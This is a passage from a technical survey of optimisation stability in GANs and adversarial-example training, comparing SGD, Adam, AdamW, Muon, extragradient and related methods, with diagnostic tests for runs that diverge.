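so that its length never exceeds a threshold c. Gorbunov and colleagues trained WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps without momentum, and tuned the learning rates and thresholds. The best FID was 67.37 with plain SGDA and 19.65 with clipping. Under SGDA the noise stayed heavy-tailed throughout, while with clipping the tails became lighter, especially for the generator. The heavy tails may therefore be partly a result of poor training as well as a cause of it.

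On StyleGAN2, every unclipped SGDA run produced only noise, with FIDs around 320. Clipping each component of the gradient separately lowered the best FID to 72.68 and produced recognisable faces, but the images were still clearly worse than those from Adam.

These results do not separate the noise explanation from the relative-speed explanation, because the effect of clipping depends on the threshold c. If c is smaller than nearly every gradient, clipping gives nearly every step the same length, as nSGDA does, whereas a c larger than most gradients affects only the rare extremes. A test with much larger batches could help distinguish the explanations, since averaging over more examples reduces noise but does not control the players' relative speeds. If noise was the main problem, unclipped SGDA should catch up with Adam in that test.

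Gorbunov and colleagues also proved that clipped SGDA converges with high probability under heavy-tailed noise, if the noise has finite variance. The number of steps grows only logarithmically as the allowed chance of failure shrinks. But the proof requires the players' combined gradient to point partly towards a solution wherever it is not zero. In the game xy, the gradient is always at right angles to the direction of the solution, so the result does not cover pure rotation.

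### Faster convergence of adaptive methods

Liu, Mroueh and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Better Understanding of Adaptive Gradient Algorithms in Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed that adaptive methods converge faster because GAN gradients accumulate slowly. Their argument starts from optimistic gradient descent, which corrects each step using the previous gradient. For both players' parameters z and their combined gradient g, the update is

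z_{k+1} = z_k − 2η·g_k + η·g_{k−1}

Optimistic gradient descent needs one new gradient calculation per step, compared with two for extragradient, because it reuses the gradient from the previous step. In the game where one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it, simultaneous gradient steps diverge. With a step size of η = 0.1, optimistic gradient descent reduces the distance from the solution to 0.6% of its starting value in 1,000 steps.

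Optimistic Adagrad adds a separate divisor for each parameter, based on the square root of the sum of all its past squared gradients. Adam's divisor gradually forgets old gradients, but this one never does. Suppose the square root grows no faster than k^α after k steps. Liu and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed to bring a weighted gradient norm down to ε is then at most proportional to

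ε^(−2/(1−α))

The comparable bound for the optimistic method without adaptive scaling is ε^(−4). The two bounds match when gradients stay constant in size, which gives α = 0.5. In runs with Optimistic Adagrad, Liu and colleagues estimated α at 0.2 for WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a Wasserstein GAN on bedroom photographs. At those values, reducing ε tenfold would multiply the adaptive method's bound by about 320 and 140 respectively, compared with 10,000 for the non-adaptive method.

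This explanation is partly circular. If the square root of the summed squares grows as k^0.2, the average squared gradient must fall as k^(−0.6). A low α therefore means the gradients are already shrinking, which is much of what the theorem is supposed to explain. Liu and colleagues measured α only in runs with their adaptive method, so the measurements do not show whether gradients would accumulate as slowly without it.

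The proof also assumes that small steps by both players together never lead away from some fixed solution. Dou and Li checked this condition in two small GANs, and it failed in both. If the best DCGAN runs keep large gradients, as Jelassi and colleagues found, then faster convergence to a point with small gradients does not explain their good images.

The experiments show that an adaptive method other than Adam can work well. On CIFAR-10, Optimistic Adagrad reached higher Inception Scores than both the non-adaptive optimistic method and alternating Adam. It also beat simultaneous Adam on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at a batch size of 128. Alternating Adam collapsed in that test, but Liu and colleagues had kept learning rates chosen for a batch size of 256 and expected further tuning to fix the problem. The learning-rate ratio also differed, at 4 for alternating Adam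 and 0.04 for the other two methods. *Solving a class of non-convex min-max games using adaptive momentum methods* (2021) reported that another adaptive method, ADAM³, had higher Inception Scores than Optimistic Adagrad throughout a 40,000-step run on CIFAR-10.

### Training GANs well without Adam

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations*, argued that GANs are unstable mainly because gradient steps follow the underlying continuous path inaccurately. They replaced plain gradient steps with the Runge–Kutta methods RK2 and RK4, as Acuna and colleagues later did for gradient reversal. They also penalised the discriminator for giving the generator large gradients, which made the Runge–Kutta methods inaccurate.

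The table shows FIDs for DCGAN on CIFAR-10 after a million steps, averaged over three runs. "Best" is the lowest FID at any point in training, and "RK4 + Adam" is RK4 with gradients rescaled by Adam.

| Method | Penalty weight | Best FID | Final FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 0.01 | 19.43 | 19.76 |
| RK2 | 0.01 | 18.66 | 18.93 |
| RK4 | 0.01 | 17.66 | 18.05 |
| RK4 | 0.001 | 25.09 | 26.93 |
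| Adam | 0.01 | 21.17 | 23.21 |
| Adam | 0.1 | 17.90 | 21.88 |
| RK4 + Adam | 0.01 | 20.45 | 27.74 |

RK4 matched Adam's best score and stayed close to it until the end, whereas Adam's score got worse by four points. Adding Adam's rescaling to RK4 made its score decline too, so the rescaling probably contributed to Adam's decline. An engineer who saves the best checkpoint can avoid most of this decline, which may be one reason Adam remains popular.

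The penalty mattered more than the accuracy of the solver. Plain steps with a penalty of 0.01 beat RK4 with a penalty of 0.001 by more than five points. Qin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.02 for plain steps. At that rate, the term in Rosca and colleagues' analysis that increases the generator's squared gradient has a weight of 0.005, so a penalty of 0.01 on the same quantity would more than cancel it.

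The results also held for larger networks. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, RK4's best and final FIDs were 11.85 and 12.50, compared with 12.11 and 20.32 when Adam rescaled RK4's gradients. On ImageNet, RK4 reached 26.16, compared with 37.05 for a standard GAN with spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input. An RK4 step took less than twice as long as a standard one. However, Qin and colleagues found that their method seemed more likely to produce invalid numbers when the GAN generated images of a requested class.

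With RK4, both players' losses stayed near their equilibrium values, log 4 for the discriminator and log 2 for the generator. So training can converge and produce good images, though neither guarantees the other. Under Adam, the discriminator's loss kept falling and the generator's kept rising, which Qin and colleagues interpret as the discriminator dominating. *Conjugate Gradient Method for Generative Adversarial Networks* treats the same pattern as a sign of convergence. Sidheekh and colleagues' ring experiment showed that such curves can accompany either success or failure.

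The conjugate gradient method combines each new gradient with the previous search direction. With constant learning rates, one version of it reached a better FID than Adam on CIFAR-10 when each method was judged by its ten best runs. But Adam's β1 was 0.5 in that comparison, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that this was too high.

### Recent GANs and Muon

Newer GANs produce much better images than the GANs used in the optimiser experiments. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) introduced R3GAN, which reached an FID of 1.96 on CIFAR-10, although R3GAN was told which class of image to generate and Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were not. Its improvements came from a more stable loss and a modern architecture. Replacing StyleGAN2's loss and removing its special techniques made the FID on face photographs worse, from 7.52 to 11.65, but redesigning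 the networks then brought it down to 7.05. It is uncertain whether SGDA would still perform so much worse than Adam on a GAN with a loss this stable.

Step length still matters in large GANs. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, found that enlarging a GAN without changing its other settings often made training diverge. They attribute this to wider layers changing their outputs more at each step. Adam, for example, moves each weight by about η, so doubling the number of inputs to a layer can double the change in its output. Normalising the gradient does not prevent this, because it controls only how far the weights move.

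Hyun and colleagues therefore made the learning rate inversely proportional to the number of channels, so doubling the width halves the rate. With this rule and extra guidance for the generator's early layers, they trained four sizes of GAN without retuning the other settings. The largest reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels after 60 epochs.

The number of updates per player also still varies. WGAN-GP's standard recipe takes five discriminator steps for each generator step. *Deep Kernel Bayesian Optimisation for Closed-Loop Electrode Microstructure Design with User-Defined Properties* (2025) updated the generator twice for each discriminator step in a GAN that generates three-dimensional electrode structures. An engineer who copies a learning-rate ratio from one GAN to another therefore also needs to check how many updates each player gets.

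Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales the update to each weight matrix to have roughly equal strength in all directions. If GANs need equal pacing, Muon's controlled step lengths should suit them, but it normally uses high momentum, which makes circling worse. The closest evidence comes from image generators that appear to have been trained without a discriminator. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026) reports that plain Muon diverged in one of four training set-ups, for both of the network designs tested. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, prevented this. The learning rate had been tuned for a different version of Muon, so a lower one might also have worked. Because this instability apparently arose without a discriminator, an engineer whose GAN diverged under Muon would need a comparison run without one before attributing the divergence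 to adversarial training.

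## Training on adversarial examples: SGD, AdamW and Muon

A classifier trained on adversarial examples minimises a single function, the loss under the worst permitted perturbation, and the attack makes that function rough. The attack starts afresh on every batch, so the classifier and the attack cannot cycle as a GAN's two networks can. Training can still fail, usually because the classifier never starts learning or because it loses its robustness while the training loss keeps falling.

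### Danskin's theorem

PGD training updates the classifier as if the perturbation δ were fixed, even though the worst perturbation depends on the classifier. A theorem of Danskin's explains when this shortcut is valid. Let the worst-case loss on an image x be

F(θ) = max over δ of L(θ, x + δ)

If L is smooth in θ and a single perturbation δ⋆ gives the maximum, the theorem states that

∇F(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ⋆)

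A small change in θ also moves δ⋆, but this movement has no first-order effect on the loss because δ⋆ already maximises it. The gradient with respect to θ on the attacked image, with δ⋆ held fixed, is therefore the gradient of the worst-case loss, and a small enough gradient descent step lowers that loss.

Real networks meet these conditions only roughly. PGD may stop at a local maximum, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor solution can give the classifier a misleading gradient. Mądry and colleagues found that this was rarely a problem in their networks. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses for each image were tightly clustered.

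Another difficulty is that when several perturbations are equally bad, the gradient at one of them may not give a direction of descent for the worst-case loss, although Mądry and colleagues state that the gradient at any worst-case perturbation does. Suppose a classifier has weights a and b, and two perturbations give losses of a + 2b and a − 2b. They tie when both weights are zero. A step down the first gradient moves the weights to (−η, −2η), where the second loss is 3η, so the worst-case loss has risen. The next step uses the second perturbation and moves the weights to (−2η, 0), where the worst-case loss is −2η, below its starting value of zero. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which studies language processing, discusses this problem and a remedy that combines the gradients from several adversarial examples.

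Near-ties are probably common, since Mądry and colleagues found that the maxima for one image had similar losses. These maxima lay about as far apart as random points in the permitted range, so a small change in the weights can switch the attack between distant maxima and change the gradient abruptly. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) proved that the possible size of this jump grows in proportion to the attack budget, the largest perturbation allowed. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, larger budgets also led to sharper minima and larger gradients at the end of training.

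In the two-weight example, the size of the bounce is proportional to the learning rate η, so lowering η reduces it. This fits Mądry and colleagues' training curve on CIFAR-10, where the loss dropped sharply each time they cut the learning rate, although ordinary training often shows the same pattern.

### Attack settings in place of a learning-rate ratio

With a budget of r per pixel, each PGD step is

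δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇x L), −r, r)

The sign function makes every pixel move by α, however small its gradient is. The classifier therefore cannot slow the attack just by shrinking the gradients, as a confident discriminator can slow a GAN's generator. Three settings control the attack:

| Attack setting | Closest counterpart with a learned adversary | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Step size α | Adversary's learning rate | None |
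| Number of steps k | Adversary's steps per model step | None |
| Budget r | Adversarial weight λ | Changes it |

The number of steps and the step size determine how close the search gets to the worst perturbation, much as the learning-rate ratio τ determines how closely a learned adversary follows its best response. The product of step count and step size must be large enough for the search to cross the permitted range. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. A pixel could therefore move by up to 14 in total, nearly the full distance of 16 from −8 to +8. Raising the budget makes the classification problem itself harder, so the loss can rise even with a perfect optimiser.

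A search that stops too early can make a classifier look more robust than it is. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested a method that stops the search early during training. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 82.5% to 86.5%, and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell only from 53.6% to 52.7%. But accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, fell from 48.5% to 46.6%.

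### Stuck predicting one class

A strong enough attack can make ignoring the input the best strategy. Take a classifier with one weight θ, one example x = 1 and the loss log(1 + e^(θx)). Without an attack, making θ more negative brings the loss towards zero. This still works against an attack with a budget of 0.6, which can only reduce x to 0.4. With a budget of 1.2, the attack can change x to −0.2, and a negative θ then raises the loss. A positive θ raises it even more, so the best choice is θ = 0, which gives the loss of a random guess, 0.69. Liu and colleagues proved that linear classifiers with more classes also end up ignoring their input when the budget is large enough.

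The proof does not cover deep networks, but they can get stuck in a similar way. Liu and colleagues tracked the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10 and found that with larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved less and the training error fell more slowly. Untrained networks had a loss of about 2.30, the same as guessing. A run that is stuck from the start stays near this value, and a run that collapses later returns to it.

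A more permanent failure can occur in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. If every unit in a layer outputs zero for every training image, no gradient reaches the earlier layers, and the later layers receive no information about the image, so the network gives the same answer every time. Adversarial training favours inactive units because a perturbation cannot change their output. Liu and colleagues found that narrow networks were more likely to develop these dead layers. Changing the optimiser afterwards would not help, because neither SGD nor Adam can recover a gradient that is exactly zero.

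Mądry and colleagues attribute the one-class failure in their small networks to limited capacity, which they argue forced the networks to give up accuracy on ordinary images to gain any robustness. Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that capacity is not the whole explanation. They trained MNIST networks with layers two and four times as wide as those in Mądry and colleagues' smallest network. Training failed to converge with a constant budget of 0.4, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, but the same networks became competitively robust when the budget rose gradually to 0.4. They therefore had enough capacity for a useful solution, but training at full attack strength throughout did not reach it.

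### Raising the attack's strength gradually

Liu and colleagues' simplest schedule starts with a budget of zero, raises it linearly to full strength by halfway through training, and then keeps it constant. On MNIST with Adam, this worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant budget and avoided divergence at high rates. Warming up the learning rate worked less well, and some runs still failed to converge at final rates of 0.0003 and 0.001.

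The benefit was smaller for networks that could already train at full strength. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the linear schedule raised accuracy under a 100-step attack from 42.7% to 44.3%. With a VGG network, it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 71.8% to 76.4%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 41.8% to 42.3%.

Pang and colleagues saw almost no effect when they raised the budget over the first 10, 15 or 20 of 110 epochs. Their schedules were much shorter than Liu and colleagues', and their networks already trained well without a gradual increase. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) used a longer warm-up, training with half the usual budget until epoch 80 and then giving each image its own budget. Accuracy on unaltered images was 86.9% with the warm-up and 84.4% without it, while accuracy under AutoAttack was about 54% either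 way. A gradual increase can therefore keep a run from getting stuck, but in a stable run it mainly improves accuracy on unaltered images.

### Failures that the training loss hides

In catastrophic overfitting, a classifier trained against a fast, one-step attack learns to resist that attack but suddenly loses robustness to stronger ones, while the training loss stays low. This happened to Mądry and colleagues' networks trained on one-step attacks. A warning sign was that the wider network classified 95.1% of attacked images correctly but only 90.3% of unaltered ones, so the attack seemed to be making the images easier to classify. A short PGD test during training would reveal the failure.

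Robust overfitting can happen even with a strong attack. The classifier keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images, but its accuracy on new images under attack starts to fall. The training loss and the accuracy on unaltered images may show no sign of this. Pang and colleagues point out that stopping PGD training early, before robustness declines, can match the gains of almost all the more elaborate methods proposed since.

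They also found that robustness depends heavily on weight decay. When they lowered its coefficient from 0.0005 to 0.0001, a wide ResNet (WRN-34-10) learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. Its best accuracy under PGD attack fell from 56.6% to 49.5%, while its accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. Comparisons of optimisers are therefore hard to interpret unless weight decay has a similar effect with each one.

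### An early comparison of SGD and Adam

Pang and colleagues compared Adam, AdamW and SGD with momentum. AdamW is a variant of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights instead of through the gradient. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network and test images | SGD with momentum | Adam | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 82.5% | 83.2% | 81.7% |
| ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 48.5% | 44.0% | 42.4% |
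| WRN-34-10, unaltered | 86.1% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | 52.2% | 46.5% | 45.8% |

None of these runs collapsed, and Liu and colleagues also trained their VGG networks successfully with Adam. On ResNet-18, Adam did slightly better than SGD on unaltered images but was clearly less robust. The optimisers therefore differed in the kind of classifier they found, not in whether the loss diverged.

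The comparison used one starting learning rate per optimiser, 0.1 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam and AdamW. AdamW multiplies the weight decay coefficient by the learning rate, so if the coefficient stayed at Pang and colleagues' default of 0.0005, each step shrank the weights by a fraction of only 5 × 10⁻⁸. With SGD, the fraction was about 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 10,000 times larger, including a tenfold increase from momentum. Weaker weight decay may explain part of AdamW's lower robustness.

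### What Muon's bound guarantees

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, added Muon to the comparison. For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running sum M of past gradients and breaks it down as M = PΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, the strengths of M in different directions. It then replaces them all with 1, so the update is

W ← (1 − ηc)·W − η·PVᵀ

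where c is the weight decay coefficient. In practice, Muon approximates PVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications.

The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. Apart from a small approximation error, each step multiplies the norm of W by 1 − ηc and adds at most η. These effects balance at 1/c, so the norm cannot exceed the larger of 1/c and its starting value. This matters for robustness because the product of the layers' norms limits how much a perturbation can change the network's output.

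The limit is very loose. At c = 0.0005 it is 2,000 per layer, which for 18 layers in sequence would allow a perturbation to grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁹. Yan and colleagues measured norms between about 1 and 55, so the limit had no effect. AdamW's steps are bounded too, although they present the limit as a difference between the two optimisers. With AdamW's default settings, no weight moves by more than about 7.3η per step, so by the same reasoning no weight can exceed 7.3/c in magnitude. For a 512 × 512 matrix, the resulting limit on the spectral norm is about 3,700 times Muon's.

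A small spectral norm did not ensure robustness either. On PreActResNet-18, the smallest network, AdamW produced the smallest norms but the least robust classifier. Yan and colleagues found that robustness was more closely related to the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest to smallest singular value. This ratio stayed near 5 with Muon and was similar with SGD, but rose to about 50 within 30 epochs with AdamW. This is a correlation in one network, so it does not show that the higher condition number caused the lower robustness.

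Yan and colleagues also prove that Muon can lower the training loss. With exact calculations and no momentum, each step lowers it by at least

η·‖G‖∗ − ½·βη²·n

where ‖G‖∗ is the sum of the gradient's singular values, n is the rank of the matrix and β limits the loss's curvature. The second term does not shrink with the gradient, so near a minimum the guarantee disappears unless the learning rate falls. The proof also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, which Liu and colleagues showed is not generally true of the worst-case loss.

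### SGD, AdamW and Muon on images

Yan and colleagues trained three convolutional networks and two vision transformers on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using a ten-step attack that adjusts its own step size. They limited perturbations in three ways: by the largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞), the sum of all changes (ℓ1), or the square root of the sum of squared changes (ℓ2). Each training run used either one type of perturbation or a random mix of ℓ∞ and ℓ1. They then measured accuracy under the union of all three types, which counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all three.

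The table shows union accuracy after mixed training. The first number in each cell comes from the checkpoint with the best ℓ∞ accuracy on a small validation set, and the second from the end of training. The last row shows ImageNet results, measured on 2,000 images.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 40.4% → 35.1% | 36.5% → 32.4% | 39.3% → 37.8% |
| WRN-34-10 | 37.7% → 31.4% | 37.2% → 35.0% | 37.9% → 37.1% |
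| WRN-34-20 | 36.5% → 33.3% | 34.7% → 34.6% | 39.2% → 11.1% |
| ViT-B | 29.6% → 24.8% | 12.0% → 13.5% | 27.0% → 19.2% |
| ViT-L | 32.5% → 26.6% | 11.2% → 10.6% | 28.2% → 21.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20.2% → 7.8% | 2.5% → 6.4% | 16.2% → 2.5% |

At the best checkpoints, SGD and Muon were close on the convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, while SGD led on both transformers and on ImageNet. Most runs lost robustness by the end. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came when Muon was used to train WRN-34-20. Accuracy under ℓ1 attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, even though accuracy on unaltered images rose from 76.4% to 86.5%. Muon often reached a low training loss sooner than the other optimisers, but engineers using it still need to save checkpoints based on accuracy under attack.

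AdamW failed most clearly on the transformers. When ViT-L was trained against ℓ∞ attacks alone, AdamW's final network correctly classified 18.1% of unaltered images and 0.7% under the union of attacks. A classifier that always chose the same class would have scored 10% on both. Muon scored 68.4% and 22.0%, and SGD scored 72.3% and 22.7%. SGD was also unreliable on ViT-L. When trained against ℓ1 attacks alone, its final network had 40.6% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 67.5% for Muon.

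Yan and colleagues do not report a search over learning rates for each optimiser. They list a starting rate of 1.0 for all convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but AdamW probably used a lower one, because at 1.0 it would move each weight by about 1 per step. On ViT-L, they lowered AdamW's rate to 0.00005 to stabilise it, but a rate that low might also have left the network undertrained. On ImageNet, SGD started at 1.0, while AdamW and Muon started at 0.0001, and they say that Muon needs more tuning there.

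Earlier results suggest that SGD was poorly tuned as well. Yan and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracies of 46.7% with Muon, 44.1% with SGD and 42.5% with AdamW for WRN-34-10 trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Pang and colleagues had reached 52.2% with SGD and 45.8% with AdamW using the same architecture and budget. The two SGD results differ by 8 points, about three times Muon's lead over SGD. Better settings for SGD could therefore eliminate Muon's advantage on this network.

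Yan and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which Rangwani and colleagues had used to smooth the task loss in gradient-reversal training. On WRN-34-10 with mixed attacks, union accuracy was 40.6% at the best checkpoint and 40.5% at the end, so the method avoided almost all of the late decline. On ViT-B, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 29.0%. The method's extra gradient calculation adds little time when the attack already needs about ten per step. In one timed comparison, training took 12% longer than with Muon.

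### Language models

These optimiser comparisons used image classifiers, so they do not establish which optimiser is most stable for adversarial training of language models. This matters because engineers usually train language models with AdamW, which did worst on the vision transformers. An attack on text may choose from a finite set of word changes, for which PGD's small steps have no direct equivalent. Danskin's theorem still applies to a finite set, but the search must find the worst change, and ties can still make a step raise the loss. If the attack instead perturbs the vectors that represent words, PGD works much as it does on images, and the attack's budget, number of steps and step size again need tuning alongside the optimiser.

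## Preventing divergence and rescuing a run

The remedy for a rising task loss depends on its cause. If hiding an attribute reduces accuracy, the engineer has to lower the adversarial weight λ or accept the lower accuracy. If the adversary learns too slowly, it needs more update steps or a higher learning rate. If the model and adversary spiral away from equilibrium, both need lower learning rates. The loss curve rarely shows which remedy applies, so the engineer also needs other measurements and a few short test runs.

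### What to log

| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | Flat at log k, for k equally common classes | The task head is guessing |
| Adversary's loss, plotted beside its chance value | Well above chance (0.69 for two groups of equal size) | The adversary cannot keep up with the encoder |
| Sizes of the task gradient and the reversed gradient at the encoder's output | The reversed gradient is larger and growing | The adversary's gradient dominates the encoder's updates |
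| Length of the feature vectors | Steady growth | The encoder's reward has no upper limit |
| Length of each network's update, divided by its learning rate | A jump to several times the usual value | Under Adam, an out-of-date divisor; under SGD, a jump in the gradient |

Measuring the two gradients separately takes one backward pass per loss, but an occasional measurement is enough to show a trend.

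*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* reports that the most informative statistics were the largest singular values of each weight matrix. In a few of the generator's layers, typically including the first, these values grew throughout training and exploded when the run collapsed. They reached no consistent threshold beforehand, so they could be used to confirm a collapse but not to predict its timing. Capping them stopped the growth but did not prevent collapse, which suggests that the growth was a symptom.

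The discriminator's loss was misleading too. It approached zero during training, then jumped when the run collapsed. The discriminator correctly classified more than 98% of training images but only 50–55% of validation images, so it had memorised the training set. Its accuracy on held-out images is therefore also worth logging.

### Five tests

Each test changes one thing. Unless noted, it starts from a checkpoint saved before the task loss rose, alongside an unchanged run for comparison. The table shows the results to expect under each of four possible causes.

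| Test | Trade-off in the objective | Slow adversary and unlimited reward | Steps too long for the rotation | Out-of-date Adam divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut both learning rates tenfold and train ten times as long | Same plateau | Loss still rises, but more slowly per step | Loss settles | Spikes shrink |
| Freeze the encoder and train a new adversary | No better than the old one | Much better than the old one | Varies with the point in the cycle | No clear prediction |
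| Set λ to zero after the failure | Task loss recovers | Task loss recovers | Task loss recovers | Task loss recovers |
| Reset Adam's averages just before a spike | Same plateau | No lasting change | No lasting change | Spike shrinks or disappears |
| Lower β1 to zero | Same plateau | Little change | Swings grow more slowly or stop | Spikes may get worse |

The learning-rate test follows from theory. Acuna and colleagues confirmed that training with gradient reversal diverges when the rate is too high, but they did not use lower rates to tell instability from a trade-off. If the run with the lower rate still diverges after the same total amount of training and the features are not growing, the learning-rate ratio τ may be too low, and the next step is to raise only the adversary's rate.

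Elazar and Goldberg's experiment supports training a new adversary, because their new adversary recovered information about race that the original had missed. If the new adversary does much better than the old one, the old one had fallen behind and needs more steps or a higher learning rate. A scheduler that tracks the loss can adjust the learning rate automatically, and a bounded encoder loss also limits the damage. If the new adversary does no better than chance, the encoder has hidden the attribute from adversaries of that design, and the higher task loss may be a consequence of hiding it. Repeating the test at several checkpoints guards against testing the encoder and adversary only at an unusual point in a cycle.

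Setting λ to zero can reveal a fifth cause, though it does not separate the other four. If the task loss stays high, the encoder may have dead units or an ordinary optimisation problem. Training from scratch with λ at zero distinguishes these, because that run will also fail if the learning rate is too high for the task alone. This test has no direct equivalent in a GAN, whose generator learns only through the discriminator.

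The evidence for resetting Adam comes from Takahashi and colleagues' networks, which had no adversary. The reset must include Adam's step counter. If only the averages return to zero, the bias correction is missing, and Adam takes the same overlong steps as after a sudden jump in the gradient. These steps could cause the spike that the engineer wants to prevent.

Theory and GAN experiments by Feng and colleagues support the β1 test. Lowering β1 has the opposite effect in minimisation, so an engineer can repeat the change with λ set to zero, which removes the adversary. If a lower β1 helps only when the adversary is present, rotation is the likely cause of the divergence. Lowering β2 to about 0.9 at the same time guards against sudden jumps in the gradient.

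### Extragradient and optimistic updates

If the tests point to rotation, the engineer can change the update rule instead of lowering the learning rates. On the game f = xy, where simultaneous steps spiral outwards, extragradient first takes a trial step:

x′ = x − ηy

y′ = y + ηx

It then returns to the starting point and moves along the gradients found at the trial point:

x⁺ = x − ηy′

y⁺ = y + ηx′

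The trial point lies further round the circle, so applying its gradients from the starting point moves the players slightly inwards. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 − η² + η⁴. The players therefore approach the solution at any learning rate below 1.

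Optimistic updates correct each step using the previous gradient, and need half as many gradient calculations as extragradient. Gidel, Berard and colleagues reach the same rule by taking extragradient's trial step with a stored gradient, which they call extrapolation from the past. On the loss xy, optimistic updates converge at learning rates below about 0.58.

*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) proved that in games of the form xᵀBy, optimistic updates bring the parameters themselves, not just their average, close to a solution. How close they get depends on the learning rate. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthened this result, proving that the parameters converge exponentially at a fixed learning rate when B is square and has full rank.

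Daskalakis and colleagues tested the method on Wasserstein GANs that generated DNA sequences six bases long. They knew the true distribution of the sequences, so they could measure each GAN's error directly. They trained 50 models for each optimiser and learning rate. When they selected models by the discriminator's loss on held-out data, optimistic SGD had a lower error than the other versions of SGD, including those with momentum. When they compared models at the end of training, an optimistic version of Adam did best.

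Optimistic SGD worked better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five. Extra discriminator steps make the generator's previous gradient a worse predictor of its next one. On CIFAR-10, optimistic Adam with one discriminator step also reached higher Inception Scores than ordinary Adam with either one or five.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues compared five versions of Adam on CIFAR-10, after searching extensively over the settings for each. The table shows the best Inception Score from each run, averaged over five runs. Higher scores are better. The label "Averaged" means that they scored a generator using the average of its weights over the run.

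| Version of Adam | WGAN | WGAN, averaged | WGAN-GP | WGAN-GP, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 6.05 | 5.85 | 7.51 | 7.68 |
| Alternating, five discriminator steps | 5.45 | 5.72 | 7.57 | 8.01 |
| Optimistic | 5.74 | 5.80 | 7.98 | 8.18 |
| Extrapolation from the past | 5.98 | 6.07 | 7.84 | 8.01 |
| Extragradient | 6.38 | 6.38 | 7.90 | 8.47 |

Extragradient beat both ordinary versions of Adam on both GANs. Without averaging, the two methods that need less compute than extragradient beat simultaneous Adam only on WGAN-GP. Averaging the weights takes little compute and does not change the training run, but with WGAN-GP it raised alternating Adam's score above extragradient's score without averaging. An engineer can therefore try averaging before changing the optimiser.

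A run's best score does not show whether the run got worse later. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) reports that GANs trained with Adam on CelebA and CIFAR-10 tended to get noticeably worse after a while, and that adding an extragradient step kept them stable.

The benefit may not carry over to gradient reversal, since extragradient did worse than plain gradient descent in Acuna and colleagues' digit experiment.

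### Consensus optimisation

*The Numerics of GANs* (2017) describes consensus optimisation, in which both players also try to shrink the gradients of both. Let w hold all the parameters and v(w) the direction in which the players would normally move. The update is

w ← w + η·[v(w) − γ·∇(½‖v(w)‖²)]

where γ sets the strength of the extra term. On xy, ½‖v‖² equals ½(x² + y²), so the extra term pulls both players straight towards the solution. Each step multiplies the squared distance by

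(1 − ηγ)² + η²

The step on xy is identical to extragradient when γ = η and to the Runge–Kutta method RK2 when γ = η/2. A larger γ gives much stronger damping, as the table shows for η = 0.1.

| Method on xy | Calculations per step | Steps to reduce the distance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | One gradient | Never |
| Extragradient | Two gradients | 926 |
| Optimistic | One gradient | 907 |
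| Consensus, γ = 1 | One gradient and its derivative | 46 |

Consensus optimisation needs more computation per step because it differentiates the gradient norm. It can also settle at a bad point, since gradients vanish at maxima as well as minima. Suppose a player tries to minimise −½x², for which zero is the worst point. Ordinary gradient descent moves away from zero, but consensus optimisation changes x by η(1 − γ)x per step, so x settles at zero if γ is slightly above 1.

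*The Numerics of GANs* compares consensus optimisation with alternating gradient steps on a convolutional GAN trained on CIFAR-10. The losses fluctuated widely with alternating steps but stayed almost constant with consensus optimisation. The improvement was larger with four convolutional layers than with three. Steady losses do not guarantee good images, though. γ also needs careful tuning, as it did in Acuna and colleagues' digit experiment.

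### Gradient penalties and the Dirac-GAN

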